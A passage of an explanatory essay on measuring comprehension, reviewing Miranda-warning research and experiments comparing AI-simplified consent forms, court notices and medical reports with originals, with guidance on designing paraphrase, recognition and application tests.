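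The everyday sentences also mentioned no legal rights. *Evaluating Miranda Rights Comprehension Among Immigrant and Formerly Incarcerated Populations* (Benzaia, 2024) describes research that uses repetition with the Miranda warning itself. In a 2024 study, Benzaia and colleagues had 31 second-language and ten first-language speakers repeat the warning. The threshold based on the first-language speakers' scores was 14 points, close to the 15 from the written paraphrases.

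Benzaia also reports that English proficiency predicted comprehension of the warning with 85.4% accuracy, which would be 35 of 41 people. If so, a general English test might largely replace a Miranda test. However, both measures relied on repetition, so people good at repeating would do well on both, whatever they understood about their rights. Pavlenko, Hepford and Jarvis used paraphrases and found that people at every level of proficiency had trouble with the warning.

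Researchers then reexamined data from the 2019 and 2023 studies to look for people who had repeated a sentence without understanding it. They had 3,700 responses from 150 people: 700 written paraphrases of Miranda sentences, 1,500 spoken paraphrases of everyday sentences and 1,500 repetitions of those everyday sentences. Some people had repeated sentences word for word even when asked to paraphrase them. The researchers tested four predictions that should hold if repetition without understanding is common, or at least possible.

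| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| In a paraphrase task, people repeat hard sentences more often than easy ones. | No. Nobody repeated the hardest Miranda sentence, and people repeated easy everyday sentences more often than hard ones. |
| People who understand less repeat more. | No. Only four of 100 people repeated any Miranda sentence, and three of them were first-language speakers. With everyday sentences, the best listeners repeated the most. |
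| Some people repeat a sentence that is clearly harder than any they can paraphrase. | Yes, but only two people, both first-language speakers. They repeated 24 and 26 of the 30 sentences, so they paraphrased very few. |
| Some people repeat a sentence perfectly in one test and fail to paraphrase it in the other. | Yes, for 34 of 470 perfect repetitions (7.2%). |

Most of the 34 failed paraphrases were incomplete or ambiguous, but 12 showed a clear misunderstanding. One woman perfectly repeated "I doubt that he knows how to drive that well", but the next day paraphrased it as a doubt about how well he could draw. The sentence has ten syllables, the supposed limit for repetition by rote. But she was one of the best second-language speakers in the study, so she may have understood the sentence on the first day and misheard it on the second. The researchers conclude that between 0% and 7.2% of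 perfect repetitions happen without understanding, and that the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range.

The figure could well be higher for second-language speakers hearing a legal text. The 470 repetitions include those of the native speakers, who presumably understood nearly all the sentences. Everyday sentences also contain few words like "waiver", which a listener can copy as a sound if the rest of the sentence is easy. We can't tell from the data, because nobody checked what people had understood right after they repeated a sentence. The researchers suggest that future studies ask people to translate each sentence into their first language right after repeating it.

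### Omissions, speaking skill and consequences

In the 2023 study, one person heard "Before he can go outside, he has to finish cleaning his room" and answered, "He has to finish this room." They may have missed the part about going outside or thought it too obvious to mention. The same doubt arises if a suspect restates the offer of a free lawyer as "I can get a lawyer". A neutral follow-up such as "Can you tell me more about that?" may help because it doesn't reveal what is missing.

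Omissions are easier to interpret in a repetition test because people must reproduce everything. Akbary and colleagues found that people left out fewer important parts when they repeated sentences than when they paraphrased them, and that their errors were clearer. For example, saying "line" instead of "light" is hard to explain as an attempt to be brief.

But repetition can't reveal whether someone knows what a right means in practice. A suspect may correctly repeat, and in a sense understand, the warning that anything they say can be used against them, yet believe that only a signed statement counts. Asking them to explain the warning in their own words could reveal this mistake, especially if the officer also asks about the risks of giving up the right, as Recommendation 6 requires. Benzaia plans to rescore the repetitions by six fundamental concepts in the warning. This should show more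 clearly which rights people lose track of, but it would not detect a misunderstanding like this suspect's.

The dispute is partly about the different jobs of police officers and defence experts. Police officers need to establish that a suspect understood, so paraphrase suits them, because a complete paraphrase in new words is close to proof of understanding. An expert for the defence looks for signs that a suspect did not understand and has good reason to use repetition, because a badly garbled repetition is good evidence of that. According to the reanalysis, too, Recommendation 6 is sound advice for police but not a standard for experts. Someone who tests an AI explanation is usually in the police officer's position and should start with paraphrase.

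Both tests also assume people are doing their best. Pavlenko describes a murder suspect from the Philippines, Iryn Meyers, who gave one language expert minimal answers in English and failed to name some letters of the alphabet. The expert concluded Meyers spoke almost no English. But Meyers had lived in the United States for nearly a decade and had passed a civil service test in English. A second expert decided Meyers was deliberately underperforming, and relied on 18 hours of recorded interviews and the written test instead. Volunteers who read AI explanations have no such motive to fail. Outside a study, people are more likely to pretend they understood, for instance to get past a consent screen.

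### Adapting the tests to AI explanations

All of these experiments used short, human-written sentences, and most participants heard each sentence only once. AI explanations are usually longer. The ChatGPT versions of clinic letters mentioned earlier averaged 348 words, and few readers would carefully restate every sentence of one. The tester can instead ask readers to restate one section at a time and score only the units that matter, such as conditions, exceptions, deadlines and costs.

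Like test questions, these units should come from the source text. Suppose a consent form contains ten important points. Explanation A covers eight of them, and readers correctly restate 90% of those eight. Explanation B covers all ten, and readers correctly restate 75%. If the tester takes the units from each explanation, A scores higher, 90% to 75%. If the units come from the form, readers of A restate 7.2 of the ten points on average and readers of B restate 7.5, so B is slightly better. This comparison still treats all points as equally important, and A would be much worse if one of the two missing points were a serious risk.

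Text on a screen also poses a problem for repetition tests, because elicited imitation works only if the sentence is gone by the time the person answers. If the text stays on the screen, anyone can copy it, and if the tester hides it, the test measures memory, whereas people using a chatbot at home can look back at the text. Repetition therefore makes more sense for explanations that people hear, for example from a voice assistant.

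Copying is also a problem for paraphrase tests. The raters in the 2019 study gave full marks for word-for-word repetition, which was reasonable for long spoken sentences but would make a test with visible text worthless. Giving no marks for copied words would be unfair, however. When asked why they had repeated some sentences instead of paraphrasing them, several master's students in the reanalysis said they saw no other obvious way to say the same thing. The plainer an explanation is, the more often this will happen, so a strict rule against copying would penalize the clearest texts. It is better to treat a copied answer as inconclusive and ask a follow-up question. In an unsupervised online study, participants could also have a chatbot write the paraphrase, which is a good reason to collect spoken answers.

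Second-language speakers should be able to answer in whichever language they prefer, if researchers can find raters who know it. If they have to answer in English, a clear explanation may get a poor score because they struggled to write their answers.

If a chatbot writes a new explanation for each participant, the tester can't tell whether a low score is due to the reader or to the text. One solution is to generate several explanations from the same request, save them, and give each one to many readers. A list of units from the source text lets the tester score them all on the same scale. For each unit, the tester should record whether the explanation stated it correctly and whether the reader did.

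The English police caution warns suspects that it may harm their defence if they do not mention, when questioned, something they later rely on in court. If an AI explanation of the caution and a reader's paraphrase both omit this condition, the explanation is at fault. If only the paraphrase omits it, the wording may be unclear, or the reader may have thought the condition too obvious to mention. If only the paraphrase includes it, the reader must have known it already or guessed. When people can ask the chatbot further questions, the tester has to save and score the whole conversation, because a later answer may supply the missing condition or contradict an earlier answer.

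Scoring paraphrases takes a lot of work, because a study with 200 readers, ten units and two raters needs 4,000 judgements. A program can score repetitions by comparing them with the original sentence, but scoring a paraphrase requires judging its meaning. A language model could do much of this, provided that the researchers first check its scores against those of human raters. The check should include wrong paraphrases that look almost right, such as "the right to have a lawyer in prison", which differs from the correct answer by only two words.

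## Vocabulary, recognition and application tests

A paraphrase test can underrate people who understand more than they can express, and Grisso expected many young offenders to have this difficulty. The project therefore tested understanding of the same warning in three other ways. People defined its key words, judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, and explained how a right works in an interrogation or trial that was described to them. Each method has its own weaknesses, so a misunderstanding that shows up in several of them is more likely to be real.

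Courts had already improvised similar tests. In the American case *In re Holifield* (1975), a young suspect gave a poor definition of "rights", then accepted a false definition as correct. The suspect also paraphrased the right to consult a lawyer as a duty to tell the lawyer "what it's about". The court recognized that these answers might be self-serving, but still doubted because of them whether the suspect had been competent to waive the right. Grisso instead asked everyone the same questions and scored the answers by fixed rules.

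### Defining the words

The vocabulary test began with nine words from the warning. All the young people in a pilot could define "statement", "silent" and "court", so Grisso dropped these and kept six. The examiner shows each word on a card, reads it out in a sentence and asks what it means. If the answer is vague, the examiner asks for more. As in the paraphrase test, each answer earns 2, 1 or 0 points, for a maximum of 12.

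The answer "to talk to" earns only one point for "consult" because it leaves out the purpose of getting advice. "You can do it" earns only one point for "right" because a full definition must include the protection, for example that nobody can tell you not to do it. The table compares the 260 adults with 431 young people aged 10 to 16, most of them in a detention center.

| Word | Adults with full marks | Adults with no marks | Young people with full marks |
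|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 90% | 6% | 77% |
| Appoint | 81% | 8% | 80% |
| Attorney | 79% | 2% | 65% |
| Interrogation | 72% | 22% | 37% |
| Consult | 44% | 7% | 28% |
| Right | 43% | 17% | 27% |

Fewer than half of the adults adequately defined "right" and "consult", but most of the others were partly correct. About 40% gave a partial definition of "right". The omission matters in a police station because a suspect who thinks of a right as a kind of permission may think the officer can withdraw it.

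Few people partly understood the word "interrogation"; they mostly knew it or didn't. Many of the young people thought it meant a court hearing, so they could easily conclude that a lawyer "at the time of interrogation" is someone they will meet at trial.

Knowing the vocabulary is not enough to understand a warning. A later study of young people in custody found that some knew the vocabulary reasonably well but had a weak understanding of the warning.

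PAR's *Standardized Assessment of Miranda Abilities*, a newer set of tests by Rogers and three colleagues, has five measures covering vocabulary, comprehension, knowledge and beliefs. Its vocabulary scale has 36 words, which the researchers chose partly by how well each one separated defendants who understood the warning well from those who understood it very poorly. This is better than picking the longest words, because some of the most troublesome words look familiar. Many defendants, for example, know "execute" only in the sense of killing someone.

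If an AI explanation has already replaced such a word, for instance by using "sign" instead of "execute", the tester should ask about the original word only if readers will meet it again, perhaps on the form they have to sign.

### Same meaning or different

The recognition task has 12 pairs of sentences, three for each of the four statements in the warning. The examiner shows and reads out a statement, then reads a second sentence, and the person says whether the two mean the same thing. They do in half of the pairs. Each correct answer earns a point, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer.

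The false sentences came from mistakes young people made when paraphrasing the warning in pilot tests. One was that the court will appoint a social worker if you have no money for a lawyer. Many young people who did well on the rest of the test accepted this as the meaning of the warning. In the paraphrase test, 86% had adequately restated the offer of a free lawyer, but only 40% of the 105 who took the recognition test got all three pairs about that offer right. When researchers gave an updated version of the test to young people in custody in the early 2000s, more than half accepted the sentence about the social worker.

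These people may have known that they would get free help but not what a lawyer does that a social worker doesn't. A paraphrase rarely reveals this gap, because few people think to mention who won't be helping them. Testers can use a recognition task to check for any mistake they have thought of, but it misses mistakes nobody anticipated, like hearing "a lawyer in prison".

When 958 students at two large universities in the southern United States did the task, the offer of a free lawyer was again the hardest statement. The right to silence came next, and it was significantly harder than the statements about evidence and about having a lawyer present, even though both of those have worse readability scores.

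### Using a right in a described case

For the application task, the examiner shows four drawings and tells a short story about each. Two show an interrogation, one shows a young person with a lawyer, and one shows a courtroom. The examiner asks five questions about the roles of police and suspect, five about what a lawyer is for, and five about whether the right to silence still applies under pressure. Each answer earns up to 2 points, for a maximum of 30. Grisso had considered staging mock interrogations instead but feared they would distress some of the young people.

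One question is whether a boy called Greg will have to talk in court about what he did wrong. He won't, because a judge can't cancel the right to silence. In the 1970s, most of the young people thought a suspect had to talk if the judge said so. In the early 2000s, almost half of 109 young people aged 16 or under still thought so, including half of those who had correctly explained the right to silence in the paraphrase test.

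Their paraphrases were not wrong. The warning doesn't mention judges, so people rely on what they already believe about authority. Another question is why a lawyer would want to know exactly what a boy called Tim did. In the later group, 17% thought the lawyer would report it to the court. Someone who believes this may know what "attorney" means and still think it's safer not to have one.

Plainer wording may improve comprehension more than application. *Measuring Youth's Knowledge, Comprehension, and Appreciation of Miranda Warnings* reports a study in which 289 adolescents watched videos of three versions of the warning, one of them written for their age group. They understood this version better than either of the others, but it outperformed only one of them in helping the adolescents appreciate what happens if they waive their rights.

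Application questions require more steps than vocabulary or recognition questions. A reader has to remember the rule, notice the relevant detail in the case and apply the rule to it. If readers manage each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, they will answer correctly only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A somewhat lower score on application questions is therefore not evidence that readers have a special problem with applying rules.

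People don't always agree on how to score an answer about a case. Lawyers told Grisso that young suspects cared mainly about whether they would sleep at home that night. Some thought that anyone who decided on this basis was not reasoning competently, while others thought it could be quite sensible for a first offender facing a night in a bad detention center. Grisso therefore recorded what young people expected to happen if they talked or stayed silent, but did not score their answers as right or wrong.

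### False beliefs that survive the warning

Nearly everyone in the United States can recite "You have the right to remain silent", but *Miranda Rights and Wrongs* (Rogers and Drogin, 2015) reports that 20% of prospective jurors, 26% of undergraduates and 31% of defendants wrongly believe that their silence will be used as evidence against them. The undergraduate figure is much lower than in the informal surveys mentioned earlier, where most college students seemed to believe something similar.

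Rogers and Drogin count about 20 false beliefs that could affect a suspect's decision to waive their rights. Many defendants think, for example, that police can't use a statement unless the suspect has signed a waiver. Sometimes the warning itself encourages a mistake. In about a quarter of US jurisdictions, it tells suspects they have a right to silence until they have a lawyer, which suggests that they will have to talk eventually.

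In a database of more than 600 defendants, most could reason at least passably about talking or staying silent. About one in seven was seriously confused about the risks of asking for a lawyer, compared with no more than 6% for any of the other choices. Some thought they would get no lawyer if they couldn't pay, and others thought a court-appointed lawyer would tell the judge what they had admitted.

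Repeating the warning doesn't seem to correct defendants' false beliefs. Defendants with fewer than five arrests held 7.6 false beliefs on average, compared with 7.0 for those with at least 40 arrests. In an experiment, defendants received five differently worded warnings and had to recall each one immediately afterwards. Their average number of false beliefs did not fall, whether they heard or read the warnings. Thirty-five people gave up at least two false beliefs, but 55 showed no improvement or got worse.

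This makes sense, because nothing in the warning states that these beliefs are false, and an AI explanation that only rewords the warning won't add that. The explanation would have to include a correction for each belief.

Such additions make a text longer. The New Hampshire Supreme Court wrote a model warning for juveniles that reassured them they would not be punished for using their rights. This longer version, which also covered other points, came to 498 words, plus another 175 for the waiver forms. A chatbot could instead ask a few questions first and correct only the person's own mistaken beliefs, an approach that seems worth testing.

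### One question about eligibility

The widest gap between factual and application questions comes from medical research. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 patients aged 10 to 18 and 99 caregivers at a children's hospital in Toronto. Participants learned about a research registry for children with a type of arthritis from either a video or a consent form, neither of which was an AI explanation, and then answered 12 true-or-false questions.

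People correctly answered about 90% of the eleven questions about facts, such as the purpose of the registry. The remaining question asked whether they were eligible to take part, so they had to compare the entry rules with their own situation. Only about 35% got it right, with almost no difference between the video and the form.

Random guessing would have produced a score of 50%, so people weren't simply guessing. The extra steps don't explain the result either. With a 90% success rate at each step, it would take ten steps to bring a score down to 35%, and people who lost track partway through could still guess the answer. Most participants must have leaned towards the same wrong answer.

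Chan and colleagues suggest that inferential questions are harder by nature, or that neither the video nor the form conveyed the entry rules. People may also assume they qualify for a study if a researcher has just explained it to them. Most of these patients did not qualify, because only 20 of the 76 had the right kind of arthritis. Another 16 had no diagnosis yet, so they may have been unable to work out the answer however well they understood the form.

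One question is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Nor does the result show that people in general understand 90% of the facts in a consent form and 35% of what follows from them. The question also had almost no effect on the total score. The median after the video was 11 out of 12, which a person could get while getting the only question about their own case wrong.

A better test would describe several invented patients, some eligible and some not, and ask about each. Then it wouldn't matter whether participants knew their own diagnosis. Guessing would also help less, because someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting one true-or-false question right but only a 3% chance of getting five out of five.

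### Numerical risk

Patients also have to understand numbers, and a true number can easily mislead. Suppose a drug lowers the chance of a stroke over ten years from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. These chances are absolute risks. A relative risk compares one chance with another:

relative risk = (2 / 1,000) / (4 / 1,000) = 0.5

absolute risk reduction = 4 / 1,000 − 2 / 1,000 = 2 / 1,000

If a drug lowers the ten-year risk of a stroke from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a chatbot could truthfully write that it halves the risk, or that it makes no difference to whether 998 of every 1,000 people have a stroke. A reader who sees only the first statement can't work out the second, because a drug that lowers the risk from 400 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000 also halves it. A good test question is therefore "Out of 1,000 people who take this drug for ten years, how many avoid a stroke because of it?" If the source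 text gives the absolute risks but the AI explanation omits them, its readers will fail this question because of the omission.

Readers can copy a frequency such as "2 in 1,000" without understanding it, even though it is more concrete than "halves the risk". Suppose a consent form says that an operation causes lasting nerve damage in 2 in 1,000 patients. The tester can ask whether this is a bigger or smaller risk than 1 in 200. It is smaller, since 1 in 200 is 5 in 1,000, but people who just pick the risk with the larger first or second number will get it wrong. The tester could also ask how many cases of nerve damage to expect from 5,000 of these operations (ten).

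The tester should also ask what the figure means for the reader. A good answer would be that about two of every 1,000 people who have the operation get nerve damage, and nobody can predict whether the reader will be one of them. "It's so rare that it won't happen to me" should get no marks, even if the reader remembers the figure correctly.

If the form adds that diabetes doubles the risk, a reader with diabetes should answer 4 in 1,000. A reader who still answers 2 in 1,000 has remembered the number but not applied it. The answer can also depend on how long someone takes the drug. If a side effect occurs in 2 in 1,000 people each year and the yearly risk stays the same, it will affect about 2% of those who take the drug for ten years (1 − 0.998¹⁰).

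A test of understanding should not score the decision itself. Two patients may both understand perfectly that an operation carries a risk of 2 in 1,000, yet one may refuse the operation because of that risk while the other hardly thinks about it.

There appear to be no published tests like this for AI explanations of numerical risk. Leonidou's shoulder documents would be a good place to start. Surgeons rated ChatGPT's versions lower for communicating risk, and testing patients could show whether that difference affects what patients understand.

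### A test for a court notice

The same methods work for a legal text. Imagine that a tenant gets a notice from a court about unpaid rent. It includes these sentences:

> The court must receive your reply within 14 days of the day you received this notice. The court may disregard a late reply and enter a default judgment against you without a hearing. You may apply for more time, but only before the 14 days end.

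The tenant asks a chatbot what this means and gets the following explanation:

> The court has to get your answer within 14 days of the day you received this notice. If your answer is late, the court can ignore it and decide against you without hearing your side. This is called a default judgment. If you need longer, you can ask the court for more time.

The explanation is clear and mostly faithful, but it doesn't say that the tenant must ask for more time before the 14 days end. The table shows a short test based on the notice, with the answers of an imaginary reader who has seen only the explanation.

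| Task | Question | Answer for full marks | Reader's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In your own words, when do you have to reply? | The reply must reach the court within 14 days of the day the notice arrived. | "They need my letter no later than two weeks after I got this." | 2 of 2 |
| Vocabulary | What is a "default judgment"? | A decision against someone who did not reply in time, made without hearing their side. | "You lose because you didn't answer in time, and they don't hear you out." | 2 of 2 |
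| Recognition | Do these mean the same? "The court has to get your answer within 14 days." "You have to post your answer within 14 days." | No. | "No." | 1 of 1 |
| Application | Sam was ill for two weeks after getting this notice. On day 20, Sam hands in a reply and asks for more time. What can the court do with the reply, and is it too late to ask? | The court can ignore the reply and decide against Sam (1 point). It is too late to ask for more time (1 point). | "They have to read it, because Sam was ill. And Sam can still ask for more time." | 0 of 2 |

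The reader scores 5 out of 7, or 71%, which would exceed the 68% comprehension threshold in the study that compared first- and second-language speakers. But if this reader fell ill and did what Sam did, they could lose the case without a hearing.

The two mistakes have different causes. In the first, the reader assumed that illness would be an excuse, although the explanation said that the court can ignore a late answer. In the second, the reader had no way to know that the tenant must ask for more time within the 14 days, because the explanation left this out. To check this, the tester can show the reader the missing sentence and ask about Sam again. If the reader now says that it is too late to ask, the omission caused the second mistake.

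One case is too few here as well, because a reader who thinks courts are always strict would get full marks on Sam's case without understanding much. The test should include cases with the opposite answer, such as a tenant who asks for more time on day 10. Another tenant could post a reply on day 13 that arrives on day 16, which would test whether readers can use the rule they recognized in the pair of sentences. For a real notice, a lawyer should check the answers, because the court's full rules may allow for illness even if the notice doesn't mention it.

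### Writing the questions

Like paraphrase units, questions should come from the source text, and testers should write them before anyone generates an explanation. Otherwise, testers working on the court notice might have asked, "Can you get more time if you need it?" and marked a plain "yes" as correct.

The wording of a question can also favor one text over another. If a question uses the same phrases as the AI explanation, people who read the explanation can find the answer by matching words, while people who read the original notice have to work out what the words mean. Questions used to compare the two should use words that appear in both texts or in neither.

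Wrong options should come from mistakes people really make, as Grisso's social worker did. In a pilot, a tester can show the source text to a few dozen people and ask open questions. For suspects who have heard the warning, Rogers and Drogin suggest "What did you see as your choices?" and, for each choice, "What did you think would happen?" The most common wrong answers become the wrong options. A language model can suggest others, but the pilot shows which ones tempt people. The tester also has to check them against the law of the relevant country.

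Matching and non-matching pairs should be equally common, as they are in Grisso's test. Some people, especially those with intellectual disabilities, tend to agree with whatever an examiner says. If most pairs matched, these people would get high scores by always saying "same".

Scores on questions with fixed options also need a correction for guessing:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (number of options − 1)

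The 105 young people who took Grisso's recognition test averaged 9.4 out of 12, or 78%. With two options per question, correcting for guessing means subtracting the average of 2.6 wrong answers, which leaves 6.8, or 57%. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. People with a false belief don't guess, so the formula can give impossible results. For the question about eligibility in Toronto, it would put the share of participants who knew the answer at −30%. Testers should therefore also report the uncorrected results and look closely at any question with a score below chance, because it may have exposed a common false belief or may be a bad question.

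Finally, the test needs a comparison group that reads nothing, like the one in MacNeal's experiment. That group already got seven out of eight questions right on average, so even a perfect text could have raised the score by only 12.5 percentage points.

Using a separate group for this is better than testing the same people before and after they read, because people can improve just by taking a test twice. When Grisso gave 24 young people the paraphrase test again two days later, nine gained one or two points and three lost points, although the average gain was not statistically significant.

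A study that compares explanations can drop a question that most people can answer without reading, because it does little to measure how much an explanation taught its readers. But a test of whether a particular tenant is ready to deal with the court should keep the question, because the tenant needs to know the answer wherever they learned it.

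## Experiments comparing AI explanations with other texts

Readers who score well on a test after reading an AI explanation might have done just as well with the original document, or better with a version by a professional editor. To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers have to give different texts to similar people and ask everyone the same questions. Several groups have done this with AI explanations, mostly of medical texts. People who read the AI version usually scored higher, but the gain ranged from about two percentage points to about thirty.

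### Three texts, one set of questions

The most informative design randomly assigns each person to read the source text, an expert's plain-language version, or an AI explanation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in education, prior knowledge and patience, so the text is the most likely cause of any large difference in scores.

An experiment that compares an AI explanation only with the original text can't show whether AI is the best choice. Suppose people answer 60% of the questions correctly after reading a hospital's consent form, and 70% after reading an AI version. If an expert's version would also produce 70%, AI does the same job faster and for less money. If an expert's version would produce 80%, the AI version achieves only half of the possible improvement. The hospital can't tell which is true without testing the expert's version. It also can't tell whether the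 gain depended on using AI, because any competent rewrite might have achieved it.

Some experiments compare AI explanations only with expert explanations and leave out the source text. They can show which explanation is better, but both could be worse than the original.

A small experiment can easily miss a real difference between AI and expert explanations, so finding no significant difference does not prove that they are equally good. Researchers can instead run a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse the AI version may be, for example five percentage points, and test whether the results rule out a larger gap. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) used this design to compare 18 AI summaries of medical evidence with 18 written by people.

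### What experts achieved with one consent form

An experiment without AI gives an idea of what an expert's version can achieve. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, started from a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke prevention study. They cut repetition, shortened sentences, put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. A health communication firm then edited the text further, for example changing "reimbursed" to "getting paid back". The resulting form was 14 pages long. The researchers also made a three-page form from a US Food and Drug Administration template.

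The researchers randomly assigned 334 US adults to one of the forms and asked them to imagine that they were patients thinking about joining the study. The sample deliberately included many people with little education. Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

| Form | Words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (21 pages) | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
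| Medium (14 pages) | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short (3 pages) | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

The medium form raised the average score by 13.6 points, or about two more correct answers out of 14. The short form had the best readability score, but its readers did not score significantly higher than readers of the original. It may have left out some of what the questions covered, and more of its readers wanted to know about the study's procedures. An AI summary of a long form could easily have the same problem, since users often ask for something short. At least 93% of each group felt well informed, so participants' own impressions did not reflect the difference in scores.

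A useful next step would be to test a fourth group on an AI model's rewrite of the same 21-page form, using the same 14 questions. Until someone does that, 13.6 points is only a rough benchmark for AI explanations, because other experiments use different texts and questions.

### The Google study

In a much larger experiment, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers used the company's Gemini models to simplify texts while losing as little content as possible. One model rewrote each text. Others graded the rewrite for readability and split the original into separate claims to check whether the rewrite kept each one. Another model used the grades to improve the rewriting instructions, and the system repeated this cycle 824 times. The simplified texts that participants read may therefore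 differ from what a chatbot writes when someone casually asks for simpler language.

The test covered 31 short excerpts on six subjects. For each excerpt, the researchers wrote two questions with five options each, without seeing the simplified version. They excluded people who had studied the subject and people whose main language was not English. Participants saw the original, the simplified version or both, and some could look back at the text while answering. The paper reports 4,563 participants, but the figures in its tables add up to 4,813.

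Among people who could look back, those with the simplified text answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the original. The gain was 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3. It varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Gain from the simplified text |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 14.6 points |
| Finance | 5.5 points |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 points |
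| Law | 3.5 points |

People who couldn't look back at the text did up to about nine points worse with either version, but the overall gain was still about four points. So simpler wording seems to help people both remember a text and search it.

Participants still got most answers wrong, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. The correction for guessing used earlier lowers the scores to about 30% for the original and 35% for the simplified version. The participants were paid survey takers with no personal need for the information, so they may have hurried. A patient worried about a diagnosis would probably read more carefully, but might gain either more or less from the simplification.

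Much of the gain on biomedical papers probably came from explaining technical words. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a certain disease. The correct option was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. The original text used the term "diffuse interstitial fibrosis" for this, while the simplified version explained that fibrosis is scarring.

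People who read that explanation may have learned what fibrosis is, or may have just matched the word "scarring" to the correct option. A question about liver disease, where the gain was 28 points, has the same weakness, because only the simplified text and the correct option mention how the body or the liver "uses energy". The researchers had not seen the simplified texts, so they can't have done this on purpose. But questions in plain language tend to share more words with a plain text, so the 14.6-point difference may overstate how much more people understood.

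The result for law is weak evidence about explanations of rights or duties that readers might have to act on. Three of the five legal texts were Wikipedia excerpts about legal doctrines, such as the rule that limits what evidence people can use in a dispute over a written contract. The others were a clause from a sample rental contract and part of a Californian form about safety features in a home. One question about the form was why the pool might be unsafe. The official answer was that the barrier might close automatically, but neither version of the text says so. There were only ten questions on law, so one bad question could noticeably affect the result.

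The excerpts were also short, because the researchers found in a pilot study that people given long texts might search for the answers instead of trying to understand what they read. Shortening the texts made the experiment a better test of understanding but less like reading a whole lease. The researchers also tried open questions, but many of the answers were too brief to score. Anyone who runs a paraphrase task with hurried online participants may have the same problem.

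### How many readers a comparison needs

The 3.5-point gain for law may be due to chance. The paper describes it as significant but doesn't give a confidence interval. The 806 participants were spread over six groups, so each group had only about 134 people. The test of biomedical texts had a similar number of participants and also used ten questions, and its margin of error was about six points either way. If the margin for law was similar, the simplified texts could have lowered scores by as much as two or three points or raised them by as much as nine or ten.

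Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who answer a question correctly after reading each text. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the texts are equally good, one experiment in 20 will find a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the difference is real, four experiments in five will detect it.

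Suppose each person answers one question and 60% get it right after reading the source text. If an AI explanation raises this to 63.5%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.232) / 0.035² ≈ 3,020 people per group.

Detecting a gain of 14.6 points, from 60% to 74.6%, requires only about 158 people per group. The sample size formula divides by the square of the gain, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

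Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions. People who get one answer right are more likely to get the others right too, so ten answers from one person provide less information than single answers from ten people. Researchers can account for this by multiplying the number of people needed with one question each by [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k, where k is the number of questions and r is the correlation between a person's answers. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed falls from 3,020 to about 850, which is still more than six times as many as Google had in each group for law.

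Adding a group that reads an expert-written version makes an experiment more expensive. If people answer 60% of questions correctly with either version, an experiment that asks each person one question needs about 1,500 people per group to show that the AI version is no more than five percentage points worse. This may be one reason researchers so often leave the expert version out. Small experiments can find large benefits, but they can't show that people would understand just as much if a hospital or court replaced its editors with AI.

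### Hospital letters and scan reports

The largest gain comes from research on discharge letters, which tell patients and their doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, wrote a fictional letter in Italian and had GPT-4 make it more accessible. In a first study, with 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for the AI letter and 2 for the original. In a second study, 791 medical and nursing students read longer letters, and the median was 4 out of 6 for the AI version and 3 for the original.

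The researchers assigned the letters by age, not at random. People with odd-numbered ages got one letter, and people with even-numbered ages got the other. Anyone who knows such a rule can predict which letter a person will get, and could recruit people accordingly. That is unlikely here, because software assigned the letters and participants didn't know there were two versions. But in the first study, the AI group had more people with a healthcare background, who would be expected to do better with any letter. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the AI letter's average advantage fell only slightly, from 1.52 points to 1.38.

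About a quarter of the people in each group of the first study dropped out before finishing the comprehension questions. The researchers calculated that the AI group's advantage would disappear only in the worst case, if every dropout from that group had scored 0 and every dropout from the other group had scored 5. Dropouts therefore don't plausibly explain the result.

The AI letter helped people without a healthcare background most. Their median score was 3.5 with the AI letter and 1 with the original, compared with 4 and 3 for people with such a background. The AI letter did not help either group find the date of the follow-up appointment. Simpler wording could hardly have helped with this, since a date looks much the same in technical and plain language.

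The benefit would not have shown up on the Gulpease index, an Italian readability formula on which higher scores mean easier text. The first AI letter scored 48.6 and the original 49.9.

A randomized trial with a newer model found a much smaller gain. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 803 people either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. The researchers prompted the model with a request a patient might make: "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" People who read the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7 on average, and those who read the original scored 5.61.

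In percentages, that is 83% compared with 80%. The difference was statistically significant in a test that compares the ranking of scores (P = 0.007). But the averages differ by only 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about 0.19, so the average benefit may be close to zero. Simplifying the report did not make people less anxious.

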